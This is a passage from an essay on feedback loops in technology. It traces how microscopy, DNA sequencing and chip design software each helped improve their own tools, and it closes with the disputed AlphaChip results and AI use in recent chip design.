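where *I* is the peak intensity of the second beam and *I*ₛ is the intensity at which it starts to switch off most of the molecules. At 99 times that intensity, the square root is 10 and the 200 nanometres shrink to 20. The formula has no lower limit, though strong light can damage tissue. Hell's group demonstrated the effect in 2000, when it improved resolution along the axis of the microscope from about 500 nanometres to 100.

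The second method finds the positions of single molecules. A molecule appears as a blur 200 nanometres wide, but each particle of light from it gives an estimate of where its centre is. Averaging 100 of these estimates cuts the uncertainty to a tenth, or 20 nanometres. This works only if the glowing molecules are further apart than the blur is wide, but a detailed picture needs them packed closely together. Betzig suggested in 1995 that microscopists could photograph different sets of molecules separately and combine the results, but he had no good way of separating the sets.

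A microscope experiment supplied one. In 1997 Moerner was studying single molecules of green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a label inside cells. Unexpectedly, he found that they blinked, eventually went dark, and lit up again under violet light. In 2002 George Patterson and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz engineered a version that stays dark until a flash of violet light activates it. Betzig realised that a weak flash would activate only a few scattered molecules, which the microscope could locate and permanently bleach before moving on to the next few. He published images made this way in 2006 with Lippincott-Schwartz and others.

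This is a real feedback loop, and it took only nine years. Microscopy revealed a property of a protein, and biologists used that property to make a better label, which made a better microscope possible. Without this loop, the improvement might have come only a little later. Two other groups published similar methods in the same year, and a third used a dye that changes its light when it binds to a membrane, with no switchable protein. But these methods also depended on detecting single molecules, which microscopists had spent years learning to do. In 1990, for example, Rudolf Rigler's group detected single molecules in liquid with a confocal microscope, which screens out stray light. The case for a feedback loop is stronger when it rests on that longer body of work than on the 1997 discovery alone.

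### Frozen proteins and better cameras

Electron microscopes with atomic resolution still gave poor pictures of proteins. A beam strong enough for a clear image destroys the molecule, and water evaporates in the vacuum. Cryo-electron microscopy deals with both problems by freezing proteins in a thin film of water, photographing them with a weak beam and averaging many faint images. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2017* (2017) describes how the method developed. Joachim Frank worked out how to align and sort the images from the mid-1970s onward. Around 1981 Jacques Dubochet and Alasdair McDowall learned to freeze water so fast that it formed a glass instead of crystals, which would have scattered the electrons. In 1990 Richard Henderson's group obtained the first high-resolution structure, from protein molecules arranged in a flat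 crystal.

Most proteins don't form such crystals. Henderson calculated in 1995 that about 10,000 images of separate molecules should be enough for a resolution of 0.3 nanometres. Averaging that many images improves the signal-to-noise ratio a hundredfold. Yet until about 2012 the resolution for most biological molecules stayed at a few nanometres. The beam made the molecules move, and averaging could not restore detail that this movement had blurred in every image. Photographic film was too slow to record the movement, and the available electronic cameras first converted electrons into light, which added noise.

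New detectors removed this bottleneck. They used CMOS chips, the same family of silicon chips as ordinary electronics, which scientists in other fields had already used to detect charged particles. Camera makers sold the detectors widely for electron microscopes from 2012–13. The detectors recorded electrons directly, with less noise than film, and fast enough to make a short video of each specimen so that software could correct for movement. Programmers had been developing statistical methods for sorting the images since the late 1990s, and these methods became much more valuable once the images were good enough.

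Resolution improved quickly. The published resolution of one large assembly of proteins from mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, improved from about 2 nanometres in 2011 to 0.6 in 2016. Researchers reached 0.18 nanometres in 2016 for an easier target, the enzyme glutamate dehydrogenase. The following year, others resolved haemoglobin, a much smaller molecule, to 0.32. Scientific American Custom Media reports that the method had produced protein images at atomic resolution by 2020. Further gains in resolution matter less once the atoms are visible.

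The detector was a spillover, but microscopists had to recognise that they needed it and adapt it. Henderson's group had used several microscopes around the world for its 1990 structure and listed the faults that limited the microscopes. Henderson also co-authored one of the first reports on the new detectors, in 2005. Microscopists contributed to the cameras because they knew exactly what was wrong with their instrument, not because of the protein structures they had solved.

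### Users who build

The clearest study of such users concerns the scanning tunnelling microscope, which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built at IBM in Zurich in 1981. It moves a sharp tip across a surface and measures a tiny electric current between the two. It needs no lens, so Abbe's limit does not apply. *Instruments of Commerce and Knowledge* (Mody, 2009) traces how the microscope spread, drawing on interviews with more than 150 people. Mody calls the people who build, use, sell and promote an instrument an "instrumental community". In this community, the same people often did several of those jobs.

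At first IBM's managers had no obvious use for the microscope. Binnig and Rohrer persuaded university colleagues to build copies, partly so that outside interest would protect the project. Academic groups gave away blueprints and software, and got improvements to the software in return. They also adapted the instrument to new materials. The original worked only on materials that conduct electricity, which excluded the oxide layer on most microchips. Calvin Quate of Stanford wanted to inspect chips, so in 1985–86 he and Binnig invented the atomic force microscope, which measures the force on the tip instead of a current.

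By 1991–92 the community had also agreed that many well-known images of DNA, taken with tunnelling microscopes in open air, were wrong, and most researchers who used the microscopes this way switched to atomic force microscopes. But sharing spread unnecessary habits too. Builders kept using a particular brand of rubber because IBM had chosen it to survive in a vacuum, even when their own microscopes had no vacuum chamber. Mody's interviews show how improvements spread, but they can't show how much later a few isolated laboratories would have made the same improvements.

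The atomic force microscope and the microchip came close to forming a loop in which each improved the other. Early users of the microscope made each tip by hand, and one group glued crushed pawnshop diamonds to strips of foil with brushes made from their own eyebrow hairs. Quate's students learned the chip industry's methods of etching silicon and began making tips in identical batches. By 1990 Quate was sending spare tips to other laboratories. Chip manufacturers later installed atomic force microscopes on the factory floor and used them to improve chips.

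A longer chain of the same kind connects microscopes with the detectors and computers that revived electron microscopy, because chipmakers had long inspected their products with electron microscopes. Zeiss added another link by developing, over more than 20 years, the optics for the machines that print today's densest chips, though those chips arrived too late to explain the detectors of 2012. Chips would surely have developed more slowly without any microscopes, but loop gain depends on what a somewhat better microscope adds. A sharper microscope probably brought the next camera chip forward only a little, because chipmakers had many other tools, far larger budgets and customers who wanted faster computers.

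## Did DNA sequencing help to build better sequencers?

DNA sequencers, like electron microscopes, improved partly because of cameras, chips and computers from other industries. But some of a sequencer's most important parts are proteins, and biologists use sequencers to find and redesign proteins, so a feedback loop is easier to imagine here than in microscopy. The fall in the price of sequencing a human genome, from about $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, also looks like the result of such a loop.

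### Three ways to read DNA

A strand of DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, called bases and abbreviated A, C, G and T. In the double helix, A always sits opposite T, and C opposite G. An enzyme called a polymerase can therefore copy a single strand by adding the matching bases one at a time.

Frederick Sanger's method, which dates from about 1976, interrupts this copying. The laboratory mixes many copies of a strand with polymerase, ordinary bases and a few altered bases that end the new chain wherever the enzyme adds one. This produces chains of every possible length. An electric field then pulls them through a gel, where shorter chains move faster. In later versions, each altered base carries a dye, with a different colour for each of the four bases, so the colours from the shortest chain to the longest give the sequence. Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2017),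 in *DNA sequencing at 40*, recall that Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam had earlier needed two years to read 24 bases. Sanger's method could read hundreds in an afternoon. It can read only about 1,000 bases at a time, because gels can't separate longer chains that differ by a single base. To sequence a whole genome, researchers break many copies of it into random pieces, read the pieces, and use a computer to join them where they overlap.

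Massively parallel sequencing, on sale since 2005, reads millions or billions of pieces of DNA at once. *The Invention of Next-Generation Sequencing* (Tsai, 2024) explains the version sold by Illumina, the largest maker of sequencers. The pieces stick to a flat surface, where polymerase copies each one into a cluster of identical strands. The machine then washes the surface with bases that carry both a coloured dye and a chemical block. The polymerase adds one base to each strand, and the block stops it from adding another. A camera photographs the surface, and the colour of each cluster shows which base was added. Another chemical strips off the dyes and blocks, and the cycle repeats. Errors build up with each cycle, so most reads are only about 150 bases long. But each wash reaches every cluster, so the cost per base falls as makers pack more clusters onto the surface.

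Nanopore sequencing does not require copying the DNA. A voltage drives charged particles and a single strand of DNA through a tiny pore, usually a protein, in a membrane. The bases inside the pore alter the electric current, and software converts the changes into letters. An unrestrained strand moves too fast to read, so developers added an enzyme that feeds it through in steps. By 2017 the longest reads had reached 900,000 bases, and the device weighed 70 grams.

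### From $95 million to $525

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked sequencing costs at the large centres it funded. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, contains the full series, which falls into five periods.

| Period | Cost per genome | Fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months |
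| October 2007 to April 2012 | $7.1 million to $5,901 | 1,200-fold | 5 months |
| April 2012 to April 2015 | $5,901 to $4,211 | 1.4-fold | 6 years |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | 3-fold | 2 months |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 2.6-fold | 5 years |

The steep fall began in January 2008, when the series switched from Sanger machines to massively parallel ones. NHGRI did not price actual genomes. It calculated

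cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage,

where 3,000 is the size of the human genome in millions of bases, and coverage is the number of times the reads cover the genome on average. NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 for Sanger reads and 30 for the shorter reads of most new machines. Between October 2007 and April 2008 the cost per million bases fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. Since each genome now needed five times as much reading, the cost per genome fell only about fivefold.

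Between April and October 2012 the cost rose by 12%, from $5,901 to $6,618. Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* reported this as the first rise on record, although the series also shows a 0.1% rise in 2005. The 2012 rise had reversed by January 2013. In late 2017 the cost jumped by 63% in a single quarter. The long flat stretches are better evidence of a slowdown than any one rise.

The series covers labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and a share of the price of the machines. It leaves out quality control, the development of new technology and software, and nearly all analysis, including finding how a person's genome differs from others. The figures come from very large research centres. A small laboratory would have paid more, and a hospital would have needed higher quality. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the figures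 are not adjusted for inflation.

### Enzymes, pores and a reference genome

Natural polymerases handle bases with dyes or blocks attached poorly. Sanger sequencing improved partly through a mutant polymerase that accepted dyed bases more readily. Illumina's method needed an enzyme engineered to add exactly one blocked base per cycle, which Shendure and colleagues call critical to its success. Nanopore developers had to find and redesign proteins to get better pores.

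Sequencing helped with this work. Engineers change a protein by changing its gene, and they usually check the change by sequencing the gene. They also find natural proteins to try in databases of sequenced genes. Without any sequencing, the new enzymes would surely have come much later, but better sequencers probably added little to the checking of genes. A polymerase gene is only a few thousand bases long. By 2004 a Sanger machine could read 600 to 700 bases for a dollar, so checking a redesigned gene cost a few dollars before massively parallel machines were on sale. Cutting that to a few cents would hardly have sped up the project, since the engineers still had to make and test the enzyme. Cheaper sequencing may have helped more by enlarging the databases, but nobody has measured how much sooner any enzyme or pore arrived as a result.

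The human reference genome is a stronger case. The Human Genome Project, which used Sanger machines, published a draft in 2001 and a finished version in 2004. Early Illumina-type machines read only 35 bases at a time, which made it very hard to assemble a human genome from scratch. With a reference, a computer only has to find where each read belongs. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences of 16 bases, which is more than the 3 billion positions in the genome. If DNA were random, a read of 35 bases would almost always fit in only one place. Real genomes contain many repeats, so some reads fit in several places. Researchers who use short reads still miss differences in those regions.

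The old sequencers thus produced a reference genome that made the new ones far more useful. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, call this a "circular story", because the expensive first genome made the later ones cheap. They add that the $1,000 genome is really a $1,000 alignment to the reference. Without the reference, fewer laboratories would have had a reason to buy short-read machines, and investors would have had less reason to fund them. But the reference did not make the machines cheaper to run. The raw cost per million bases, which doesn't depend on a reference, fell about 6,000-fold between October 2007 and April 2012. The gain from a first reference genome also comes only once per species. Later versions filled gaps and corrected errors, which helped much less.

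Users also found faults in the machines. In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, Schloss describes how the genome centres bought new sequencers early, told the makers about their weaknesses and helped other laboratories adopt the improved versions. The centres employed engineers for this purpose. Even so, Richard Myers, who took part in the project, recalled that changing one step of a working production line could disrupt all the others. His solution was to keep development almost separate from production, but close enough that developers knew which step was slowing the line.

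### What came from outside

Sequencer makers borrowed heavily from other fields. Sanger machines used lasers to light up dyes attached to the DNA, and massively parallel ones needed cameras and computers that could handle huge numbers of images. Ion Torrent replaced the camera with a transistor that senses the ions released when a base joins a strand. Programs that match reads to a reference genome took ideas from data compression. Pacific Biosciences observes single polymerases at work in holes narrower than half a wavelength of light, which its founders learned to make in a nanofabrication laboratory. Its reads had an error rate of about 10% in 2017, but the errors were random, so reading the same stretch repeatedly averaged them out.

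NHGRI's graph allows a rough check on the role of computing, because it includes a line showing what a genome would have cost if the price had halved every two years, as the price of computing power roughly did. Between October 2007 and April 2012 that line falls about fivefold, while the actual cost fell 1,200-fold. Cheaper computing therefore can't have produced the steep fall just by lowering the computing bill. It could still have been essential, because nobody could have processed billions of short reads on the computers of 1980. November (2018), in *More than Moore's Mores*, criticises NHGRI's comparison for glossing over this contribution and the question of who was responsible for the progress.

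US government funding is one explanation for the improvement in sequencers. In 2004 NHGRI began a programme to cut sequencing costs a hundredfold in five years and another hundredfold in the next five. It committed $220 million to more than 40 academic groups and 27 companies. *DNA sequencing at 40*, by Shendure and colleagues, credits the programme with direct or indirect support for nearly every successful commercial sequencer. Costs fell about 3,200-fold between October 2004 and October 2014, against a goal of 10,000-fold. *The future of sequencing* (Greenleaf and Sidow, 2014) also attributes much of the progress to NHGRI's investments. Some of this testimony comes from interested parties. Schloss, who worked at NHGRI, and Shankar Balasubramanian, who co-founded Solexa, the company whose method Illumina bought, both co-wrote *DNA sequencing at 40*. Tsai gives more weight to private investment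 and patents once Solexa had begun to turn its idea into a product.

Public funding and spillovers are also hard to separate, because the grants paid for some of the spillovers. NHGRI deliberately recruited physicists and engineers, and 35 of the 67 researchers who won grants under the programme between 2004 and 2013 had never been funded by NHGRI's parent agency. Some projects took a long time. David Deamer and Daniel Branton had the idea of nanopore sequencing in 1989, received a grant in 1995 and showed in 1996 that DNA could pass through a pore. The first commercial device followed in 2015. Other projects led to unexpected results. In 1991 the biologist Edward Cox won a grant to try reading DNA with an atomic force microscope. He and a physicist colleague became interested in how DNA stretches, and a student of theirs founded a company that now maps very long DNA molecules.

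Nobody has divided the fall in cost among these causes, and an exact division may be impossible, since a massively parallel sequencer needs its enzyme, camera and computer all at once. But the timing shows that the biggest fall came from a change of method. If costs had kept halving every 20 months, as they did in the Sanger years, a genome would have cost about $1 million in April 2012, roughly 200 times the actual cost. The feedback from sequencing was necessary for this change, but most of it came from sequencing that already existed by 2004. There is little sign that each fall in price then did much to cause the next.

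### Why the fall slowed

The slowdown after 2012 coincided with a loss of competition. In the late 2000s at least half a dozen companies were racing to sell massively parallel machines. By 2017 development of three of the main rival systems had stopped, and Illumina dominated the market. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2019 that Illumina's machines generated more than 90% of the world's sequencing data. Tsai lists patents, well-timed licences and aggressive litigation among the reasons for its success. A company without serious rivals has less reason to cut prices, and NHGRI's series records what laboratories paid, not what it cost Illumina to make the machines and chemicals. We therefore can't tell from the series whether the technology stopped improving or Illumina kept the gains. But the timing doesn't prove that the loss of competition caused the slowdown, because rivals may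 have left the market after Illumina had built the better machine.

The chemistry may also have been approaching its limits. Accuracy was already above 99.9% for most reads, and Illumina's reads could not go much beyond 300 bases without losing accuracy. Improvements to Sanger sequencing had likewise become marginal by 2004. But the threefold drop in 2015 is evidence against a hard limit on cost. It came with Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines designed to run in parallel. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the chemistry was largely unchanged.

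Lack of demand is the explanation that fits the evidence least well. The total output of the NHGRI centres grew threefold between April 2012 and April 2015, and tenfold between then and November 2020, even though the biologist Neil Hall argued, in a commentary that Grant quotes, that "no new doors will be opened by cheaper, faster sequencing". Weak demand may explain the end of the series, when NHGRI's large programme was winding down. In each of the last two quarters the centres produced the equivalent of about 23 genomes, compared with roughly 17,000 in the three months to February 2020. The final figure of $525 is therefore weak evidence of what a busy centre would have paid in 2022.

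No comparable public series has replaced it. Our World in Data's copy still ended in 2022 when it was archived in November 2026, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve could now cover so many kinds of machine and data. The figures for later years are mostly company claims, collected in Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024, since updated). Illumina claimed a price of $200 per genome by 2024. Ultima Genomics, a newer company, launched a machine that year aimed at a $100 genome, and later announced an $80 genome. In February 2026 Element Biosciences introduced a benchtop machine that it also advertises at $100 per genome. These prices aren't directly comparable with NHGRI's $525, which includes labour and overheads. If they are even roughly right, costs have started falling again since new competitors arrived, which supports the view that weak competition was part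 of the problem. Illumina still holds about 80% of the market.

### From reading DNA to understanding it

As sequencing became cheaper, preparing the DNA and analyzing the results took up a larger share of the time and money. Long DNA breaks easily, so long-read machines can now read longer pieces than most laboratories can prepare. By 2017, the length of their reads depended more on the preparation than on the sequencer. *The real cost of sequencing* describes analysis as a growing share of the cost of research. If analysis cost a steady $1,000 per genome, it would make up about 14% of the total when sequencing cost $5,901 and 66% when sequencing cost $525. Halving the price of sequencing again would then lower the total by only 17%.

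Interpreting a genome is harder still. Any two people's genomes differ in millions of places, and for most of those differences nobody knows whether they matter. Shendure and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the ability to sequence human genomes had "vastly outpaced" the ability to interpret them. Doctors who sequenced the genes of patients with a suspected single-gene disorder reached a diagnosis in about 25% of cases. November cites a small 2014 study in which sequencing patients' whole genomes led mostly to confusion and waste. Cheap sequencing has also been slow to produce new medicines.

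Prenatal testing avoided this bottleneck. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the fetus, and if the fetus has an extra copy of a chromosome, slightly more of the fragments come from that chromosome. The laboratory only has to count the fragments from each chromosome, without knowing what any gene does. In 2008 two research groups showed that this works, and doctors adopted the test faster than any earlier molecular test.

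Cheaper sequencing helps somewhat with interpretation. A genetic difference found in many healthy people is unlikely to cause a severe disease, and by 2017 one public database held data from more than 135,000 people. With tens of millions of genomes, researchers might be able to identify the positions where almost nobody carries a change, presumably because changes there are fatal. This would show that a position matters, but biologists would still need experiments on cells and animals to find out what it does, and faster sequencers do little to shorten those experiments.

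## Did computers speed up the design of better computers?

Cheaper and faster chips helped revive electron microscopy and made massively parallel sequencing possible. Engineers also use computers to design the chips for later computers. In the university lectures *Digital Systems Design Automation*, Raghunathan writes this feedback loop as a short computer program: design the next generation of chips with today's computers, and repeat forever.

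### From a description to a layout

An engineer starts by describing what a chip should do, in a language much like a programming language. One line might specify that a circuit adds two numbers and stores the result on each tick of the chip's clock. A synthesis program turns the description into a list of logic gates, which are small circuits of a few transistors each, and the connections between them. Other programs place the gates, lay out the power supply and the clock signal, and route the wires. The result is a set of shapes that the factory prints in layers on silicon.

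Other programs check the work at each stage. A simulator runs the design on test inputs, a formal verification tool tries to prove that a circuit always behaves as specified, and a timing tool checks that signals arrive before the next clock tick. Kahng and Koushanfar's *Evolving EDA Beyond its E-Roots* credits all this software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), with raising designers' productivity by many orders of magnitude over five decades.

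Modern chips would not exist without earlier chips to help design them. Raghunathan considers manual design feasible only for the simplest chips. In the late 1990s, the industry expected designers, who already had good software, to complete about 4,500 transistors per person per month by 2002. At that rate, one person would need more than 1.8 million years to design a chip with 100 billion transistors, which is fewer than today's largest chips have.

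The loop clearly exists, but its strength is harder to judge. Many layout problems have no known fast exact method, so programs look for good approximate answers. Even so, a typical program's running time may grow with the square of the number of components, in which case a chip with twice as many components takes four times as much computing to design. If the new computers are twice as fast, the next design job still takes twice as long as the last. Raghunathan adds that the effective speed of computers has grown much more slowly than the number of components. With faster computers alone, the loop would therefore have slowed down, so programmers had to keep finding better algorithms. Some of these, such as programs that solve very large logical puzzles, later proved useful in other fields.

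Most of the improvement in the chips themselves came from manufacturing. Factories kept making transistors smaller, so the number on a chip doubled every two years or less. Sustaining this trend, known as Moore's law, took more and more researchers. Design software made it possible to use the extra transistors, but in the 1990s the industry began to fear that the software would not keep up.

### The gap that SEMATECH feared

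In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, warned that chip capacity was growing much faster than chip designers' productivity. Raghunathan reproduces its projection for a large chip with a three-year design cycle. The last column below can be calculated from the others.

| Year | Transistors on the chip | Design staff | Design cost | Transistors per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
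| 1997 | 13 million | 210 | $90 million | 1,700 |
| 1998 | 20 million | 270 | $120 million | 2,100 |
| 1999 | 32 million | 360 | $160 million | 2,500 |
| 2002 | 130 million | 800 | $360 million | 4,500 |

People usually quote two growth rates from the warning. The number of transistors grows 58% a year, or tenfold over five years, while the number of transistors per staff-month grows 21% a year, or 2.6-fold over the same period. Companies could make up the difference only by enlarging their design teams by about 31% a year. If the trend had continued to 2012, a single chip would have needed some 11,600 people for three years.

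In *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013), Harry Foster, who is the chief verification scientist at Siemens' chip design software business, gives SEMATECH's rates as about 40% a year for manufacturing capacity and 20% for design productivity. The design rate matches the one in the first pair of figures apart from rounding, but the two capacity rates assume different versions of Moore's law. In an earlier set of Foster's slides, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn’t everybody doing it?*, 58% corresponds to a doubling every 18 months and 41% to a doubling every two years. After ten years, capacity would have outgrown productivity about 14-fold on the first pair of figures and a little under fivefold on the second.

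By either pair of figures, design teams should have become enormous. Foster argued in his talk that the industry never felt the gap, and he based his explanation on a survey of chip projects from 2012. Reuse was a large part of the explanation. A company designs a processor core or a memory controller once, checks it, and then uses the finished block in many later chips or sells it to other companies.

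Suppose 80% of a new chip's transistors are in blocks that have already been designed, and fitting those blocks in takes a tenth of the work of designing them. The chip then needs 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 of the work it would have taken from scratch. Transistors per staff-month rise 3.6-fold, although nobody designs new circuits any faster. If fitting the blocks in takes a quarter of the work of designing them instead, the rise is only 2.5-fold. Companies often underestimated this work, according to Design & Reuse's *Effort behind reusing IP blocks is underestimated* (2007), which reports a comparison of 1,200 chip projects at more than 35 companies.

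The industry's own planners also relied on reuse. Electronic News' *IP Reuse Can Usher in a Renaissance* reports that the 2003 edition of their roadmap expected 75% of future productivity gains to come from reused blocks and 25% from better software and methods. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* estimated that designing a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million, and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design methods since 1993, which included automated layout and the reuse of small blocks. This 23-fold saving comes from a cost model built by people who worked on design methods, so it's better evidence that the effect was large than of its exact size.

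Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reported from a later survey that by 2020 designs had grown, while design times had shortened and team sizes had stayed about the same. But chipmakers did not close the gap completely. Kahng and Koushanfar note that each new manufacturing process doubled the number of transistors that could fit in a given area, while leading products fit only 1.6 times as many. After three new processes, a product would contain about half the transistors that the process allowed.

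Reuse also makes this loop different from the one in Raghunathan's short program. An old chip runs the software used to design its successor, and its design can also be reused in the successor. The benefit of reusing the design doesn't depend on how fast the old chip was.

### Checking becomes the bottleneck

Verification means checking that a design, result or system is right. Chip designers do a lot of it because they can't patch a faulty circuit as they would a program. They have to correct the design, pay for a new set of masks to print it, and wait for the factory. Manufacturing took weeks in 2001, according to the ITRS, while design and verification took months or years. On microprocessor projects, verification engineers already outnumbered designers by two to one.

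Foster warned in 2013 that verification would be a more serious problem than the design gap, because the effort it required was growing at a "double exponential rate". A circuit with *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, and under Moore's law *n* itself grows exponentially. A few hundred bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers can only test a tiny sample of these states, or prove general statements about small parts of the design.

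Reuse helped with verification too. Siemens reported that by the 2012 survey, teams were writing 24% less new verification code than a few years earlier, and their use of ready-made verification blocks from outside had risen by 138%. But checking each design block separately does not guarantee that the blocks will work together. For example, a power manager may correctly switch off an idle memory just as another correct block is about to read from it.

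The usual measure of success is whether the first version of a chip to come back from the factory is good enough to go into production. Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, a survey firm, have asked engineers about this since 2007. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the share of projects that succeeded was historically about 30%, then fell to 24% in the 2022 survey and 14% in 2024. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a share of 5% in 2026.

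Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if verification looks difficult. According to its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers, while Wilson carried out the survey. Siemens left its own customer list out of the 2024 sample to reduce bias. The 2024 survey had 597 participants and the 2026 survey had 604. Of those 604, 320 worked on the kinds of chip the success figures cover, and the other 284 worked on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. If all 320 answered the question, 5% of them is only 16 people.

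The fall from 24% to 14% is the least reliable part of the series. Until 2022 the organisers recruited from industry lists, including members of Siemens' own training site. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that from 2024 they used a sample provider that screened people for relevant experience, but the 2024 report describes a random sample from purchased industry lists. Some of the fall may therefore be due to a change in who answered. The 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited in the same way, and the drop from 14.4% to 5% is too large to be due to chance with samples of this size.

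First-silicon success may have fallen for reasons other than engineers getting worse at checking. Foster writes that the 2026 data do not establish any single cause. More of the participants now work on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to verify and depend heavily on software. Companies are also making more chips. Matt Graham of Cadence, which sells design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without a matching increase in staff. Newcomers to chip design lack experience. Some designs now combine several pieces of silicon in one package, and one of them may need adjusting.

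Other second versions are planned or follow a change in the specification. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a rival of Cadence, attributed 70% of repeat versions to design errors caused by such changes. He said some large chipmakers budget for up to four repeats. A company that can afford it may prefer to find the last faults in real silicon, which runs far faster than a simulation. First-silicon success would then fall even if verification methods were improving.

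For most of the past twenty years, however, the success rate stayed within a fairly narrow range while designs became much larger. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) takes this as a sign that verification was keeping up. So Foster's 2013 warning, like SEMATECH's in 1997, described a real pressure but came at least several years too early.

The share of time spent on verification is a more direct measure of the bottleneck. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts it at roughly half of project time. By Amdahl's law, making design ten times faster without speeding up the checking would speed up the whole project by a factor of only

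1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8.

Even if design took no time, the team would finish only twice as fast. If checking also took half as long, the team would finish four times as fast. In practice, teams check some blocks while they are still designing others, so eliminating design time could save less than half of the schedule.

The limit holds only if checking stays as slow as before, and engineers are now applying AI to checking too. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI for verification beyond trial projects, mainly to find the causes of faults, write tests and measure how much of a design the tests cover. Siemens defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning methods. Only 9.0% had integrated it throughout their work, and the main obstacles were connecting it to existing tools, poor data, and difficulty in trusting or explaining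 the results. AI's rapid adoption has coincided with the fall in first-silicon success, but designs also changed, so the survey can't show how much AI has helped.

### AI lays out chips for AI

Google began using AI to design parts of its AI chips several years before language models could write useful circuit descriptions. In 2020 its researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, for macro placement, the step that positions a chip's large finished blocks, mostly memories. AlphaChip puts these blocks on a grid one at a time and receives a score once everything is in place. Through reinforcement learning, it learns over many attempts which choices lead to good scores.

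Routing the real wires after every attempt would take too long, so the score is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the thing one cares about. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula as

cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion,

where lower is better. For each connection, the program estimates the wirelength as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains all the points to be joined. Density measures how crowded the fullest tenth of the grid is, and congestion measures how many wires compete for space in the worst places. The weights γ and λ determine how much crowding matters compared with wirelength. A layout with a good score may still turn out to be slow or use too much power.

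The researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers. The six hours did not include its earlier training on 20 other blocks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes its use in three generations of the TPU, the chip that Google designs for its AI systems. AlphaChip was trained on blocks from earlier TPUs. It laid out more of the chip with each generation, and its layouts had shorter wires than those of Google's engineers. The chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own products.

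Other researchers had trouble confirming that AlphaChip was better than existing software. Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, could not get all the data and code, so they rebuilt the missing parts. They found that Google's released program started from a layout made by other design software, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Their experiments showed that starting from this layout could improve the results considerably. In their tests, AlphaChip did not outperform established methods.

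Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, who had worked on AlphaChip, objected in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many programs to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested the method on outdated designs. Skipping the practice stage was a serious omission because AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience.

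The San Diego group then ran new tests for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which it revised after Google released a trained version of AlphaChip. The group added practice and computing power, dropped the older designs, and doubled the permitted training time, although some runs still did not converge. It also routed the wires fully instead of relying on the proxy. On three public designs, AlphaChip's best layouts needed 9% to 44% more wire than those from a commercial Cadence program. AlphaChip narrowly beat the human layout on one design and lost on the other two.

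Google has still not published results on public designs. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, asked for some while reporting on the dispute but received none. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 and removed the warning a year later, when it published an addendum with more details of the method. The best-known critique, Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, also has a notice attached, because its publisher is investigating whether Markov made proper disclosures.

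Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPU, which is good evidence that its layouts work. To show that AlphaChip sped up the loop, Google would need to compare it with the best other software. The *Nature* paper reported better results than an academic layout program and simulated annealing, an older search method, but did not test AlphaChip against Cadence's commercial program. Google's internal version may be better than the one outsiders tested. Without evidence of that, the public tests suggest that the next TPU would have arrived at about the same time with a commercial program. Researchers are still trying to make the approach work as well as experts do. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn, and proposes learning from experts' layouts instead.

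By 2026, AI was contributing to much more of the design process. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. OpenAI reported that it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models had sped up parts of the work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a figure of about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. It also reports that AI reduced the area of two kinds of computing unit on the chip by 8% and 10%.

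A custom chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Jalapeño was therefore designed quickly by either count, but its speed is much less remarkable by the longer one. Tom's Hardware suggests that Broadcom also saved time by reusing much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI.

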